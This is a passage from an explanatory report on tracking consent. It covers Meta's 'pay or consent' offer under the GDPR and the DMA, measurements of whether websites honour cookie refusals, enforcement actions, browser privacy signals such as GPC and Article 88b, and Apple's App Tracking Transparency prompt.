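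The 2023 judgment seems to contradict this, because the Court accepted that a company could charge a fee. The EDPB replies that the Court was mainly discussing the rule against making a service depend on unneeded consent. An equivalent paid version may solve that problem and still leave others, such as harm to people who can't pay. The reply is sound, since the Court told the German judges to examine all the circumstances, but Meta has a fair point too. The Court was considering a dominant social network when it mentioned a fee, so it presumably thought that such a network could sometimes charge one.

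The EDPB recommends a third option, a free version without behavioural advertising, meaning advertising based on a profile of what someone does. This version could still show advertisements that match the page or topics the user has picked from a list. The EDPB accepts that platforms have no duty to offer free services, but presents the third option as the easiest way to prove that consent was freely given.

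Industry groups criticized the opinion within days. IAB Europe (2024), which represents online advertising businesses, said it was at odds with the Court's case law and expected it to increase legal uncertainty well beyond the large platforms. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, warned of a "two-speed data protection regime". The opinion applies only to large platforms, but it uses the general legal test, which can give different results for Facebook and a local newspaper because their users are in different positions.

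### The Commission's decision

The European Commission assessed the same offer under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms, and the Commission designated Meta as one in September 2023. Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining people's data across its services unless it gives them a specific choice and they consent.

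On 23 April 2025 the Commission found that Meta had broken this rule, and fined it €200 million. The decision covers the period from March 2024, when the duties became binding, to November 2024, when Meta changed its offer. Barczentewicz quotes and explains the Commission's reasoning in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* A gatekeeper has to offer a less personalised but equivalent version to people who refuse consent. That version may be of lower quality where this follows directly from using less data, but the Commission considers a subscription fee to be a condition of access, not a difference in quality. So if Meta gives the tracked version away, it can't charge for the less personalised one.

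This is stricter than either the Court's ruling or the EDPB's opinion, both of which leave room for an appropriate fee. The Commission can defend the difference because the Court was interpreting the GDPR, and the DMA separately requires a specific choice. Meta calls the decision unlawful and has said it is appealing. It also complains that the Commission kept changing its demands while refusing to approve any proposal in advance.

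Barczentewicz, a critic of the decision, objects that the Commission ignored small businesses that depend on cheap targeted advertising. He also quotes the Commission's statement that the DMA "does not safeguard such business models from any constraint it mandates". The Commission would consider a platform's losses only if they threatened the viability of its European operations. If that reading survives the appeal, the argument that free services need funding will carry little weight in cases against gatekeepers. It could still succeed for newspapers, which the DMA does not cover.

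### Meta's later versions

| Version | Choice for users in the EU | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Personalised advertising, a subscription without advertisements, or leaving | The Commission found a breach of the DMA |
| November 2024 | The same, plus a free version with "less personalised ads" | The Commission began a separate assessment |
| January 2026 | A new screen offering full data sharing with fully personalised advertising, or less data with more limited personalisation | The Commission acknowledged the change and planned to gather evidence on it |

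The free version of November 2024 still used some personal data, which Barczentewicz lists as a person's age, gender, location and device, the content on the screen, and how she engages with advertisements. Because engagement with advertisements is a record of behaviour, this version may fall short of what the EDPB recommended even if it satisfies the DMA, which requires only less personalisation. Some of its advertisements could not be skipped. Meta can describe these as a consequence of using less data, but a company could also use them to make refusing unpleasant, and regulators would find it hard to tell which was the reason.

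Design mattered here as it does for cookie banners. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, objected that Meta showed the less personalised option later in the process, described it in unclear and loaded language, and made the later steps look unimportant. The Commission separately had doubts about the preselection of the fully personalised version.

In December 2025 the European Commission announced that Meta would offer a new choice from January 2026. The Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes it as the first such choice on Meta's social networks, which suggests that the Commission considered the 2024 version inadequate.

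Meta and its critics still disagreed in March 2026. Meta claimed full compliance in its annual report to the Commission (Meta, 2026) and listed the new consent model under "mandated changes". BEUC concluded that the January version still broke the DMA, the GDPR and consumer law. It called for periodic fines where appropriate, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *Organização dos Consumidores da UE alerta que modelo da Meta viola normas*. In Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026), campaigners urged the Commission to act.

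As of early October 2026, neither a Commission verdict on the January version nor a judgment in Meta's appeal appears to be public. In June, the EU's General Court ruled on a different matter, annulling Meta's gatekeeper status for Marketplace, its classified-advertising service, and upholding it for Messenger (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

### What people choose

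There is little public evidence on how people choose between paying and consenting, either on news sites or on Meta's platforms. Meta's subscriptions never caught on, even after the company cut the price, and TecnoAndroid reports that a Meta executive called interest in them "very low". From this we know that users did not subscribe in large numbers, but not what share paid or what share consented.

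Low uptake could mean that most people don't mind tracking, that they mind it but would pay less than €120 a year to avoid it, or that they can't spare the money. The banner experiment by Farronato and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the first explanation, because about four extra seconds cut refusals by two-thirds. At McDonald and Cranor's price for leisure time, four seconds are worth half a cent, and Meta's lower monthly fee was about 2,000 times as much. People probably think harder about a one-off decision on Facebook than about a banner, so the comparison shows only that small obstacles deter many people who would otherwise refuse.

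The formula for the minimum share of acceptances caused by a layout also works for a fee. Suppose 62% of people would accept tracking if refusing were free, which is roughly what Farronato and colleagues estimate for Americans' acceptance of cookies, and 98% accept when refusing costs €10 a month. The 98% is an assumption. Then at least (98 − 62) / 98, or about 37%, of those who accept do so because of the fee. Replacing these guesses with real numbers would require comparing similar users with and without a free way to refuse.

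Meta may have some of that evidence. When it added the free version in November 2024, the Commission asked it to show the change's practical effect, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*. The share of users who switched to that version would be informative, but it would probably understate how many wanted to, given BEUC's complaints about the design.

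### When a refusal is free enough

The EDPB names no acceptable price. One possible benchmark is the income a company loses when a user refuses tracking. If a user brings in €6 a month with tracked ads and €4 with ads matched to the page, a version with page-matched ads would need a €2 fee to make up the difference. Meta's subscription removed all ads, so its price had to replace all of the advertising income, and someone who minded tracking but not ads had to pay to remove ads as well.

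A fee that covers the company's loss may still be too high for a student or a pensioner. The EDPB considers a fee inappropriate if it stops people from refusing tracking. Fees also add up across sites. Three euros a month may be a fair price for one news site, but a reader who visits 20 such sites would pay €60 a month to avoid tracking. A regulator who examined each site separately might find nothing wrong.

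A company can't defend its offer by pointing to a competitor's, but users' consent is more doubtful when they have no realistic alternative. This is the best reason to treat news sites more leniently than Facebook. That reason weakens if most news sites in a country adopt consent or pay, since a reader who leaves one will likely meet the same demand at the next.

A free option with less tracking does the most to make refusal voluntary. The regulator no longer has to decide what price is fair, and the football parent can keep her group whether or not she has €10 to spare. Meta can probably bear the cost, but a small publisher might not be able to, which is a reason to require the option from dominant platforms first. The option also has to be as easy to find as the others, and no worse than the loss of data requires. Otherwise refusing will be free but will take more time and patience.

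## What happens after the click: compliance with cookie choices

A visitor who presses "Reject all" sees the banner disappear but can't see whether the website stops tracking her. Researchers can check by having an automated browser visit thousands of websites, press the buttons, and record which cookies the sites set and which companies the browser contacts. Their results suggest that refusing prevents most of the extra tracking that accepting would start, but often doesn't stop the tracking that began when the page loaded.

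### From a click to a stored record

Many European banners follow the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a technical standard that IAB Europe, the advertising trade body, created to pass people's answers to advertising companies. When the reader in Lyon presses "Reject all" on her newspaper's banner, the consent management platform running the banner turns her answer into a short code, the TC String, and stores it in her browser. According to *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* (2024), the code covers the purposes for which companies want her data and separates uses based on consent from uses based on legitimate interest. Advertising companies with software on the page can request the code through a standard function, which *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) describes. After decoding it, they are supposed to use her data only as it allows.

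The code does not stop a company from receiving her data. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) criticises online advertising because websites contact the advertising companies as normal, attach the refusal, and rely on them to discard the data. Each contact reveals her internet address and often the page she is reading. If a company keeps the data anyway, neither she nor the newspaper is likely to find out.

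Some data uses also continue after a user refuses everything, because the TCF includes "special purposes" that users cannot refuse. IAB Europe released version 2.3 of the standard in June 2025 and gave companies until the end of February 2026 to adopt it. According to *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026), this version adds a field that records which companies the banner disclosed, which removes an ambiguity about companies that combine special purposes with claims of legitimate interest.

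The stored record can also be wrong. *User Tracking in the Post-cookie Era* (2021) summarises a study of about 23,000 European websites in which 141 sites recorded consent before the visitor had chosen, and 27 recorded it after she had refused. These were about 10% and 5% of the sites the researchers could test for each fault. Even when the record is correct, the site may not follow it. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) examined the cookies on TCF sites instead of the records and found likely tracking on 85.6% of sites before any choice and on 81.9% after a refusal.

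### The Belgian case against IAB Europe

In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 over the TCF. The authority decided that the TC String is personal data, that IAB Europe shares responsibility for it, and that the framework had no valid legal ground for processing it. IAB Europe replied that it had only written a standard and had no access to anyone's code, and appealed to a court in Brussels, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

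The Court ruled in March 2024 that a TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an internet address. It also held that IAB Europe can be jointly responsible for recording people's preferences, because it sets the rules its members follow, but that this responsibility does not automatically extend to what advertisers later do with the data. In May 2025 the Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds but reached similar conclusions and upheld the fine. It rejected the authority's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for data processing in the advertising auctions that use TC Strings.

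The rulings make IAB Europe responsible for how the system records a refusal. Responsibility for ignoring a refusal mostly lies with individual advertising companies, and a single banner can list hundreds of them. A user who suspects that one of them has kept her data would have to work out which.

### Tracking before an answer and after a refusal

Bouhoula and colleagues selected 97,090 websites popular in 15 countries and visited them in 2023 from German internet addresses. Their software found each site's cookie banner, read the button labels, clicked each option separately, and browsed further pages to collect cookies. A separate model sorted the cookies into necessary ones and those used for analytics or advertising, which generally need consent. The researchers counted a site as tracking users only if it had at least two analytics or advertising cookies.

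By this test, 73.4% of the 48,843 sites with a banner tracked visitors who had not answered it. Of the 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4% tracked visitors after they pressed it. Only 16.2% of the sites that ignored a refusal relied on legitimate interest, which European regulators do not accept as a way around the cookie rule.

The researchers also checked 500 random sites by hand. Of the sites the software had flagged for ignoring a refusal, 90.7% had actually done so, which would lower the 65.4% to about 59%. But the software caught only 62.8% of the violations, so the true rate may well be higher. The size of this correction is uncertain because the software excludes a site from the comparison if it misses the reject button.

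Popular websites were more likely to offer a reject button, but also more likely to ignore refusals. In the top popularity band, 54.6% of sites lacked a reject button, compared with 63.8% in the lowest band. Among sites that had one, 70.1% in the top band still tracked people who used it, compared with 57.2% in the lowest band. The researchers describe this as a "façade of compliance".

Two later studies found lower rates. In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) crawled 14,000 websites between January and October 2025 to look for newer dark patterns, including refusal buttons that don't work. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) reports how many sites let an outside company set a long-lasting cookie.

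| Study | Before any answer | After a refusal | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouhoula and colleagues, 2023 crawl | 73.4% | 65.4% | At least two analytics or advertising cookies |
| Singh and colleagues, EU banners, 2025 | 44% | 23% | Cookies set without consent or despite refusal |
| *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* | Over 40% | Over 40% | A persistent cookie from an outside company |

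The studies measured different things, so these rates don't show a trend. Bouhoula and colleagues counted a website's own analytics cookies, which the third study left out. They also calculated the refusal rate only for sites with a reject button, while Singh and colleagues divided by all 838 EU banners they found, including any that could not have ignored a refusal because they offered no way to refuse.

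The figures from Singh and colleagues need the most caution. The researchers claim 99% accuracy, but their table of error rates omits these two patterns, which they checked only by comparing the cookies they collected with those from a second crawler. They count a refusal as fake if any cookie remains, though a site may need one to remember the refusal. They also found no banners that hid the refusal behind "More options", which is hard to reconcile with their finding that refusing took more clicks than accepting, or was impossible, on 61% of EU banners.

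### How much tracking a refusal prevents

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) measures how much sites track, not just whether they do, by counting every request that the browser sent to an address on standard lists of trackers. The researchers tried to visit 3,000 websites from the United Kingdom in May 2026, reached 2,061 and found a banner on 1,058. They made a separate visit for each answer to the banner and kept the page open for a minute each time.

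| Visitor's answer | Mean tracker requests | Median tracker requests | Mean cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 43.4 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Accept | 218.5 | 51 | 50.6 |
| Reject | 44.5 | 18 | 12.8 |

Refusing cookies left the average number of tracker requests almost unchanged from before any choice was made. Accepting led to a fivefold increase, so refusing was useful, but it did not stop the requests that sites were already making. Tracker requests were higher after a refusal than before any choice on 62% of the 602 sites where the crawler managed to refuse. Clarke and Mehrnezhad compare this with the 65.4% found by Bouhoula and colleagues, but a single extra request was enough for a site to be counted.

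Some requests made before a visitor answers the banner are lawful. British law has diverged from the EU's, and since February 2026 it has allowed some low-risk analytics without consent. A missing banner isn't evidence of tracking, and some of the 1,003 sites without one may not be subject to British law. Half of these sites made seven tracker requests or fewer, although the mean was 35.9.

Most such tests start with an empty browser, but real users carry cookies from sites they visited earlier. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) tested browsers that already held tracking cookies and found that they sent them as soon as a page loaded, before the visitor could accept or reject cookies. If she rejected them and reloaded the page, the browser sent about 25% fewer of the old tracking cookies on average. So a company whose cookies someone once accepted on a recipe site may still recognise her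 on other sites where she refuses them.

The GDPR says withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Singh and colleagues found no way to withdraw consent on 42% of the EU sites with cookie banners. Of the sites that offered a way, 57% made it harder than the European guidelines allow, by the researchers' reading. Before *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* appeared in 2024, no study had tested whether websites pass a withdrawal on to the companies that received the original consent.

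Other requests for consent also leave out withdrawal. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, used language models to find and read 3,598 web forms, such as newsletter sign-ups, on 5,823 English-language sites. They report violations on 94.1% of the forms. Most forms (89.6%) did not mention that people could withdraw consent, while only 1.4% had a pre-ticked box. In a check of 150 forms by hand, their tool caught 98.6% of the violations and correctly cleared 99.1% of the compliant cases. The study could assess only what the forms displayed, not whether companies honoured people's answers.

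### The spread of the reject button

The visible part of compliance has improved. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed old banners from two web archives for 11,364 sites in 30 European countries. It compared 25 points in time between September 2018 and September 2024, using a version of Bouhoula and colleagues' software. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

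The exact share of banners with a reject button is uncertain. In a manual check of 500 sites, the method captured only 53.2% of the banners. The software recognises only about two-thirds of the banners that lack a reject button, which could make the share with one look too high. The archives also recorded the pages from American addresses, though most banners appeared wherever the visitor was. These problems affect every year, so the upward trend is more reliable than the percentages. In 2026 Clarke and Mehrnezhad visited a worldwide sample of sites from the United Kingdom and found that half of the banners offered an equally prominent way to refuse. In 2020, 11.8% met the basic conditions, although the two studies used different tests and samples.

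Dimova and colleagues tried to explain who brought about the change. For each country, they measured the share of banners with a reject option, which in 2024 ranged from 60.6% in Denmark to about 14% in Lithuania and Bulgaria. Across 23 countries, this share correlated with the number of enforcement cases (r = 0.42) and more strongly with whether the regulator had published guidance (r = 0.62). The researchers credit the French regulator, the CNIL, with a large effect, and one of them works there.

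The correlations can't establish that guidance works better than fines, because a country that cares about privacy may have both an active regulator and careful websites. Slovakia reached 42.7% with no recorded cases or guidance. In France, reject buttons did not increase noticeably after the CNIL issued its recommendations in 2020 or after the grace period ended in March 2021, but they did after it fined Google and Facebook.

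### Fines and complaints

The CNIL can enforce the cookie rule directly against foreign companies, whereas GDPR complaints about Google or Meta usually go to the Irish regulator. In December 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. Google announced a new banner across Europe the following April. Dimova and colleagues found that 16% more French sites had a reject option by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. Other countries also improved during 2022, so the fines may not account for the whole rise.

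The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, targeted smaller companies. In May 2021 it sent complaints to more than 500 websites that used banners from OneTrust, a large consent management platform, and gave them a chance to fix the problems before it went to regulators. Dimova and colleagues write that 42% of the sites had done so by August, but the figure probably refers to individual violations rather than sites, because noyb still filed 422 formal complaints. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33.3% in March 2021 to 47.5% in December 2022.

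Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners drove most of the improvement and that consent management platforms did little. They point out that noyb wrote to the owners, that banners websites built themselves improved at about the same time, and that no major platform moved all its customers to a compliant design. But in 2024, 55.2% of Cookiebot's banners had a reject option, compared with 13.4% for a free tool called Cookies Consent and 26.7% for banners without a platform. These differences may arise because careful owners choose better platforms or because a platform's default settings matter. Regulators have mostly acted against owners, so the platforms' slow response is weak evidence of how they would respond to fines. Dimova and colleagues also want closer oversight of the platforms and a standard signal that the user's browser would send.

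In September 2025 the CNIL fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million. Shein's French website set advertising cookies as soon as people arrived, and kept setting new ones and reading old ones after they pressed "Refuse all". On the same day the CNIL announced a €325 million fine against Google, partly for putting advertisements among people's emails in Gmail without consent, and partly for not clearly telling people who were creating an account that advertising cookies were a condition of using its services.

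A smaller case shows how long it can take to establish whether a website honors a refusal. Noyb complained about the website of the French *Vanity Fair* in December 2019. The CNIL ordered the publisher to comply in 2021 and closed the case in 2022. It then checked the site again, found that it still set cookies before visitors consented and after they refused, and fined the publisher €750,000 in November 2025.

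American companies have no general duty to ask before tracking people, but they can be liable for ignoring a setting they offer. In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco ordered Google to pay about $425 million, or about $4 each, to some 98 million users who had switched off its "Web & App Activity" setting. Google had continued to collect data on what they did in other companies' apps that contained its analytics software. Google argued that the setting only controlled what it saved to a person's account, that it had disclosed this, and that it did not link the remaining data to anyone's identity. The jury found that Google had invaded the users' privacy but had not acted with malice, so it awarded no punitive damages. The users had asked for more than $31 billion. Google said it would appeal.

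### Better buttons and actual tracking

Tracking has changed less than banners have. *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR* (2019) found that the number of third-party cookies in real users' browsing had hardly changed since before the regulation. The closest thing to a repeated measurement since then is a pair of studies of websites that use Cookiebot. The first found that 66.4% ignored a refusal, and Bouhoula and colleagues found 55.2% about two years later. That may be a modest improvement, but the samples differed.

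By a rough calculation, a visible reject button alone would reduce tracker requests by about 5%. In the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, 61% of people accepted everything when the banner offered both choices, and 66% did when the option to refuse was hidden in the settings. Suppose people who behaved this way visited the sites that Clarke and Mehrnezhad measured, and that each person who accepted caused 218.5 tracker requests and everyone else 44.5. The average would be 159 requests per visit without a visible reject button and 151 with one. If websites also made no tracker requests for people who had not accepted, the average would fall to 133. This combines the behaviour of Americans with a worldwide sample of websites visited from the United Kingdom, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

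Most of the tracking in this example comes from people who click "Accept", and neither a reject button nor its strict enforcement would change that. The effect is much larger for a person who refuses. A working reject button prevents about four-fifths of the requests to track her, and the rest would stop if the site waited for her answer before tracking.

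## Choosing once: browser privacy signals and Apple's tracking prompt

Someone who refuses tracking on one website has to refuse again on the next, and sometimes on the same site the following day. Repeated requests wear down people's attention, so one way to repair consent is to ask less often and more uniformly. With a privacy signal, a person sets a preference once in a browser or device, which then sends it to every website she visits. Since 2021, Apple has instead required iPhone apps to show people the same short question before tracking them across other companies' services, and the phone enforces part of the answer.

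### How a signal works

When a browser requests a page, it sends the website a few lines of information, such as the user's preferred language. A privacy signal adds one more line. Global Privacy Control (GPC), the main signal in use today, adds "Sec-GPC: 1". Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, explains that the browser can also expose the setting as a property that programs on the page can read.

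The signal reaches the website before the site sends anything back, in time for the site to avoid loading any trackers. A banner can collect an answer only once the page has started to load, and by then many sites are already tracking the visitor.

But a website can ignore the signal, and the browser can't detect what the site does with the data it receives. Whether signals work therefore depends on who has to obey them.

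### Do Not Track

The first widely available signal was Do Not Track, which several browsers added around 2011. A user ticked one box, and the browser sent every site a signal that she did not want to be tracked. The advertising industry ignored it (Dachwitz 2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*).

No law required anyone to obey the signal, and a site that obeyed it when its competitors did not would have lost income to them. Privacy groups and advertisers also disagreed about what it meant. Privacy groups wanted it to stop companies from collecting data, while advertisers wanted it to stop only targeted advertisements and still let them collect much of the data. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer would send the signal by default, and advertisers objected that a default did not express anybody's choice. The objection was self-serving but not absurd, since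 the European Court of Justice later rejected pre-ticked boxes as consent for a similar reason. The group writing a technical standard for Do Not Track closed in 2019 without finishing it.

European lawmakers came close to giving such signals legal force. Article 21(5) of the GDPR already allows people to use automated means to object to data processing, but Liberties, a European civil-liberties group, points out that nobody designated a signal for doing so. In the late 2010s, the European Parliament tried to make one binding as part of a reform of the ePrivacy rules, but industry resisted and the attempt failed.

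Germany then tried a similar approach on a small scale, creating a legal framework for consent managers, which store a person's answers for individual websites and pass them on. At the last moment, the digital ministry made the answers non-binding, so trackers may ignore them. According to Dachwitz, the federal data protection commissioner had certified one such service by June 2026.

### Global Privacy Control in the United States

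GPC is technically much like Do Not Track, but California already had an opt-out law, and the state's 2020 regulations under it required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid request to stop selling a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal.

*Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* (Kollnig, 2026) reports that websites in twelve American states are now legally required to honour GPC, and that hundreds of thousands of websites support it. Kollnig is a researcher who works on such signals and wants Europe to adopt one. In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint enforcement sweep against companies that did not honour GPC.

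A signal of this kind suits an opt-out law. If the reader of the strike story opened her newspaper's website in Sacramento, her browser would send her opt-out with its first request, and she would not have to look for a link at the bottom of the page. The signal covers only the sale and sharing of her information, so she may still see advertisements, and the newspaper can still record which articles she reads.

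Until now, people who wanted to send the signal have had to choose a browser that offers it or install an extension. California's Opt Me Out Act, which became law in October 2025, will require every browser to offer an opt-out signal by January 2027, but users will still have to switch it on. Experience with pre-ticked boxes on cookie banners suggests that many people will keep the default, so how many people use the signal may depend on how prominently browser makers display it.

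### Article 88b

Silence already counts as a refusal in Europe, so a signal that repeats the refusal would add little unless it also stopped the site from asking. Websites, meanwhile, want a way to receive consent.

The European Commission tried to provide both in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that it proposed on 19 November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the two main articles on cookies. Article 88a would have moved the cookie rule into the GDPR wherever personal data are involved. It would have let people refuse with one click and barred a site from asking again for six months. Article 88b would have required websites to accept consent or refusal in machine-readable form from a browser or operating system.

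In the preamble to its proposal, the Commission argues that people who refuse consent often see the same request at every visit and may agree just to make it stop. It says they should be able to express their choice in a browser's settings, in the EU's planned digital identity wallet or by other suitable means. Websites would have to respect the signal once technical standards for it existed.

The Commission exempted media companies because, it argued, journalism depends on advertising income. The newspaper in Lyon could have ignored the reader's signal and still shown her its banner. If she reads a lot of news online, the reform would have spared her fewer banners than its supporters' slogan, "Kill the cookie banner", implies.

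GPC could not eliminate cookie banners in Europe without a change in the law. A May 2026 study, reported in Rijo (2026), *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, found that it could only reduce their number, because the European cookie rule applies to anything a site stores on a device, whether or not anybody sells the data. *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, proposes as a partial solution that regulators define GPC as a refusal of consent and an objection to advertising that follows people between sites, and forbid banners for those purposes. Advanced Data Protection Control, a more elaborate signal that Vienna University of Economics developed with civil-society groups including noyb, also lets users consent to particular companies for particular purposes.

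### The industry's objections

Advertisers and large platforms opposed Article 88b mainly because they expected people to refuse consent. *Europe's Cookie Rules Are Broken*, an unsigned industry paper lodged in the German parliament's lobbying register, puts the average consent rate on European websites at around 70% and predicts that it could fall to as little as 25% under a single prompt from a browser or operating system. The paper estimates that European businesses would lose €40–50 billion a year in revenue. It also predicts that publishers would have to charge readers or close, and that small companies would lose their cheapest way of reaching customers.

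Each of these numbers has a weakness. The 70% comes from Didomi, which sells consent banners, and the 25% comes from research on Apple's prompt, which asks a different question on a different device. The paper also estimates that each further percentage-point fall in consent would lose €600–800 million. At that rate, a 45-point fall would lose €27–36 billion, well short of the headline figure. PPC Land reports that the estimate relies on outside academic research and proprietary figures, and that Google supplied no company data for it. Noyb accused Google of assuming, in its own lobbying paper, a central switch that would turn off all advertising. The Commission's draft instead provided for choices site by site.

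If the forecast is right, though, the formula for the minimum share of acceptances that a layout causes gives (70 − 25) / 70, or 64%. At least that share of the people who now "consent" would not do so if a browser asked them. Some of them would refuse because the browser asks only one question, and a person may trust her local paper but not want tracking in general. The rest consent only because of how websites ask today, and it's hard to see why the law should protect revenue that depends on that.

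The supporters' evidence is also thin. Kollnig argues that online advertising did not collapse in California, and that advertisers will keep buying ads whatever the signal says. But GPC users have so far been people who went looking for the setting, and the signal covers only the sale and sharing of personal data. California's experience shows that websites can implement a signal, but not how their income changes when most visitors send one. That may begin to become clear in January 2027.

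The legal objection is stronger. A person who tells her browser "yes to everything" knows neither which companies will receive her data nor why, so her consent is neither specific nor informed. The industry paper's claim that a general "no" is equally meaningless doesn't follow, because European law sets those conditions only for a yes. A browser signal could therefore express a general refusal, and each site could ask for consent separately.

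Opponents also warn about the power of the companies that make browsers and operating systems. A few companies would word the question, choose the default and transmit the answers, and some of them also sell advertising. *Kraj cookie bannera?*, an article in the Croatian business weekly *Lider*, raises the same concern from outside the industry. Oddly, this argument helps Google, which makes Chrome and lobbied for the deletion of Article 88b. Kollnig recalls that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* supported GPC early on because they hoped it would make them less dependent on Google.

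Noyb claims that browser signals would save Europeans hundreds of millions of hours a year. Farronato and colleagues measured 7.3 seconds for a plain banner. At that rate, 400 million Europeans who each saw one banner a day would spend about 300 million hours a year on them, so the claim is plausible even if a signal removed only some of the banners.

### From the June draft to the October position

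In May 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's negotiations, extended the duty to operating systems and added a clause against companies favouring their own services. Twelve member states had asked for an assessment of the economic effects first. Germany, France and Poland, among others, opposed the signal, and Cyprus dropped Article 88b from its draft of 18 June.

Nineteen organisations, companies and academic groups tried to revive it. In noyb's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 10 September, they urged the Commission, the Council and the Parliament to support binding signals. Most of them believe the rest of the package weakens privacy, but they backed Article 88b as the one measure in it that would make life simpler for ordinary people.

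The letter did not change the governments' minds. On 21 October, under the Irish presidency, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a formal negotiating position that again left out a browser signal. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report by the German news site Netzpolitik. Germany did so because it wanted an impact assessment, more relief for small companies and stronger protection of trade secrets, not because it wanted the signal included.

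| | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Council's position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from a browser | Binding once standards exist, except on media companies | None |
| Cookie rule | Moves into the GDPR where personal data are involved | Stays in the ePrivacy Directive |
| Asking again after a refusal | Not for six months | Not for four months |
| Main exemptions from consent | Requested services, aggregated audience measurement and security | Requested services, audience measurement and device security |

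The Council's text would remove some banners, because a site that only counts its visitors would no longer need one. Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit* reports that the text would also let people refuse with one click. The pause after a refusal helps with sites that people visit often, so a reader who refuses her newspaper's request would see it again at most three times a year. But a person who visits 900 sites in a year could still face a first request on every one that wants to track her.

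The signal could still return. The Parliament has to adopt its own position before it negotiates with the Council, and its members have tabled amendments that would keep or strengthen Article 88b. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, expected the Parliament's position in February 2027. One of the two members in charge of the file calls for "a real deregulation agenda", while the other rejects any compromise on data protection. On 10 November the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the signal as removed entirely from the Council's text.

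### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency in April 2021 without waiting for a law to require it. Apps must ask permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. The question has the same form in every app, with the buttons "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", though the developer may add a short explanation. Each app can ask only once, and users can refuse all apps in advance by turning off these requests in the phone's settings.

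The phone carries out part of the refusal itself. Companies used to recognise a phone across apps by its advertising identifier, a code that Apple assigns to the device. When a user refuses tracking, the app receives a row of zeros instead of this code. Do Not Track, by contrast, relied on companies choosing to honour the request.

Most people refused. In the first weeks, Flurry, an analytics company whose software runs inside many apps, estimated from a sample of a few million daily users that roughly 4% of users in the United States and 12% worldwide allowed tracking. The industry paper's 25% comes from a 2024 study by Baviskar and colleagues. Such rates are lower when they include people who turned off all requests than when they include only people who saw the question.

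These rates are far below the 70% that European banners obtain, and also below the roughly 62% of Americans who, Farronato and colleagues estimate, meant to accept cookies. Equal buttons can't explain the second gap, because Farronato's comparison banner had them too, but the wording may. Apple asks whether an app may "track" you, while banners mention cookies, and a person can dislike being tracked but not mind cookies. Apple's wording describes the practice more plainly, but it mentions no benefit to the user unless the developer adds one. Even when the question is uniform, whoever writes it has a great deal of influence over the result.

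Refusing Apple's prompt limited one kind of tracking more than tracking overall. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues compared two versions of 1,759 iPhone apps, one from before Apple's new rules and one updated to comply with them. Apple's system prevented apps from reading the advertising identifier without permission, but the average number of tracking libraries, outside code that collects data for other companies, stayed about the same. Many apps still collected enough device details to recognise a phone by its combination of features, a method called fingerprinting. The researchers found some apps using a shared identifier built this way, against Apple's rules. The study examined the apps' code and the data they sent, so it does not measure how many people companies still tracked.

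Competition authorities objected to how Apple used its position. France's authority fined the company €150 million in March 2025. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found the prompt's design neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt did not amount to valid consent under European law, so app makers had to show their own request as well. Users had to agree twice to allow tracking but could refuse it once. The authority thought this hurt small publishers most, because they depend on other companies' data to sell advertisements.

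Germany's competition authority reached a preliminary view in February 2025 that Apple held other companies to stricter rules than itself. Apple defines tracking as combining data across companies, so its prompt does not cover what Apple learns about a person from its own shop, accounts and services. Italy fined Apple about €98 million over the prompt in December 2025. Apple says the system protects privacy and denies favouring its own business.

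The three cases make the warning about browser makers more credible. In them, one company wrote the rules, enforced them and sold advertising. A law that sets the wording and also binds the platform could avoid much of this conflict of interest. The clause against self-preference in the Council's May draft was an attempt at this, though the industry paper criticizes it for leaving the details to a future standard with no fixed timetable.

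### What a single choice can repair

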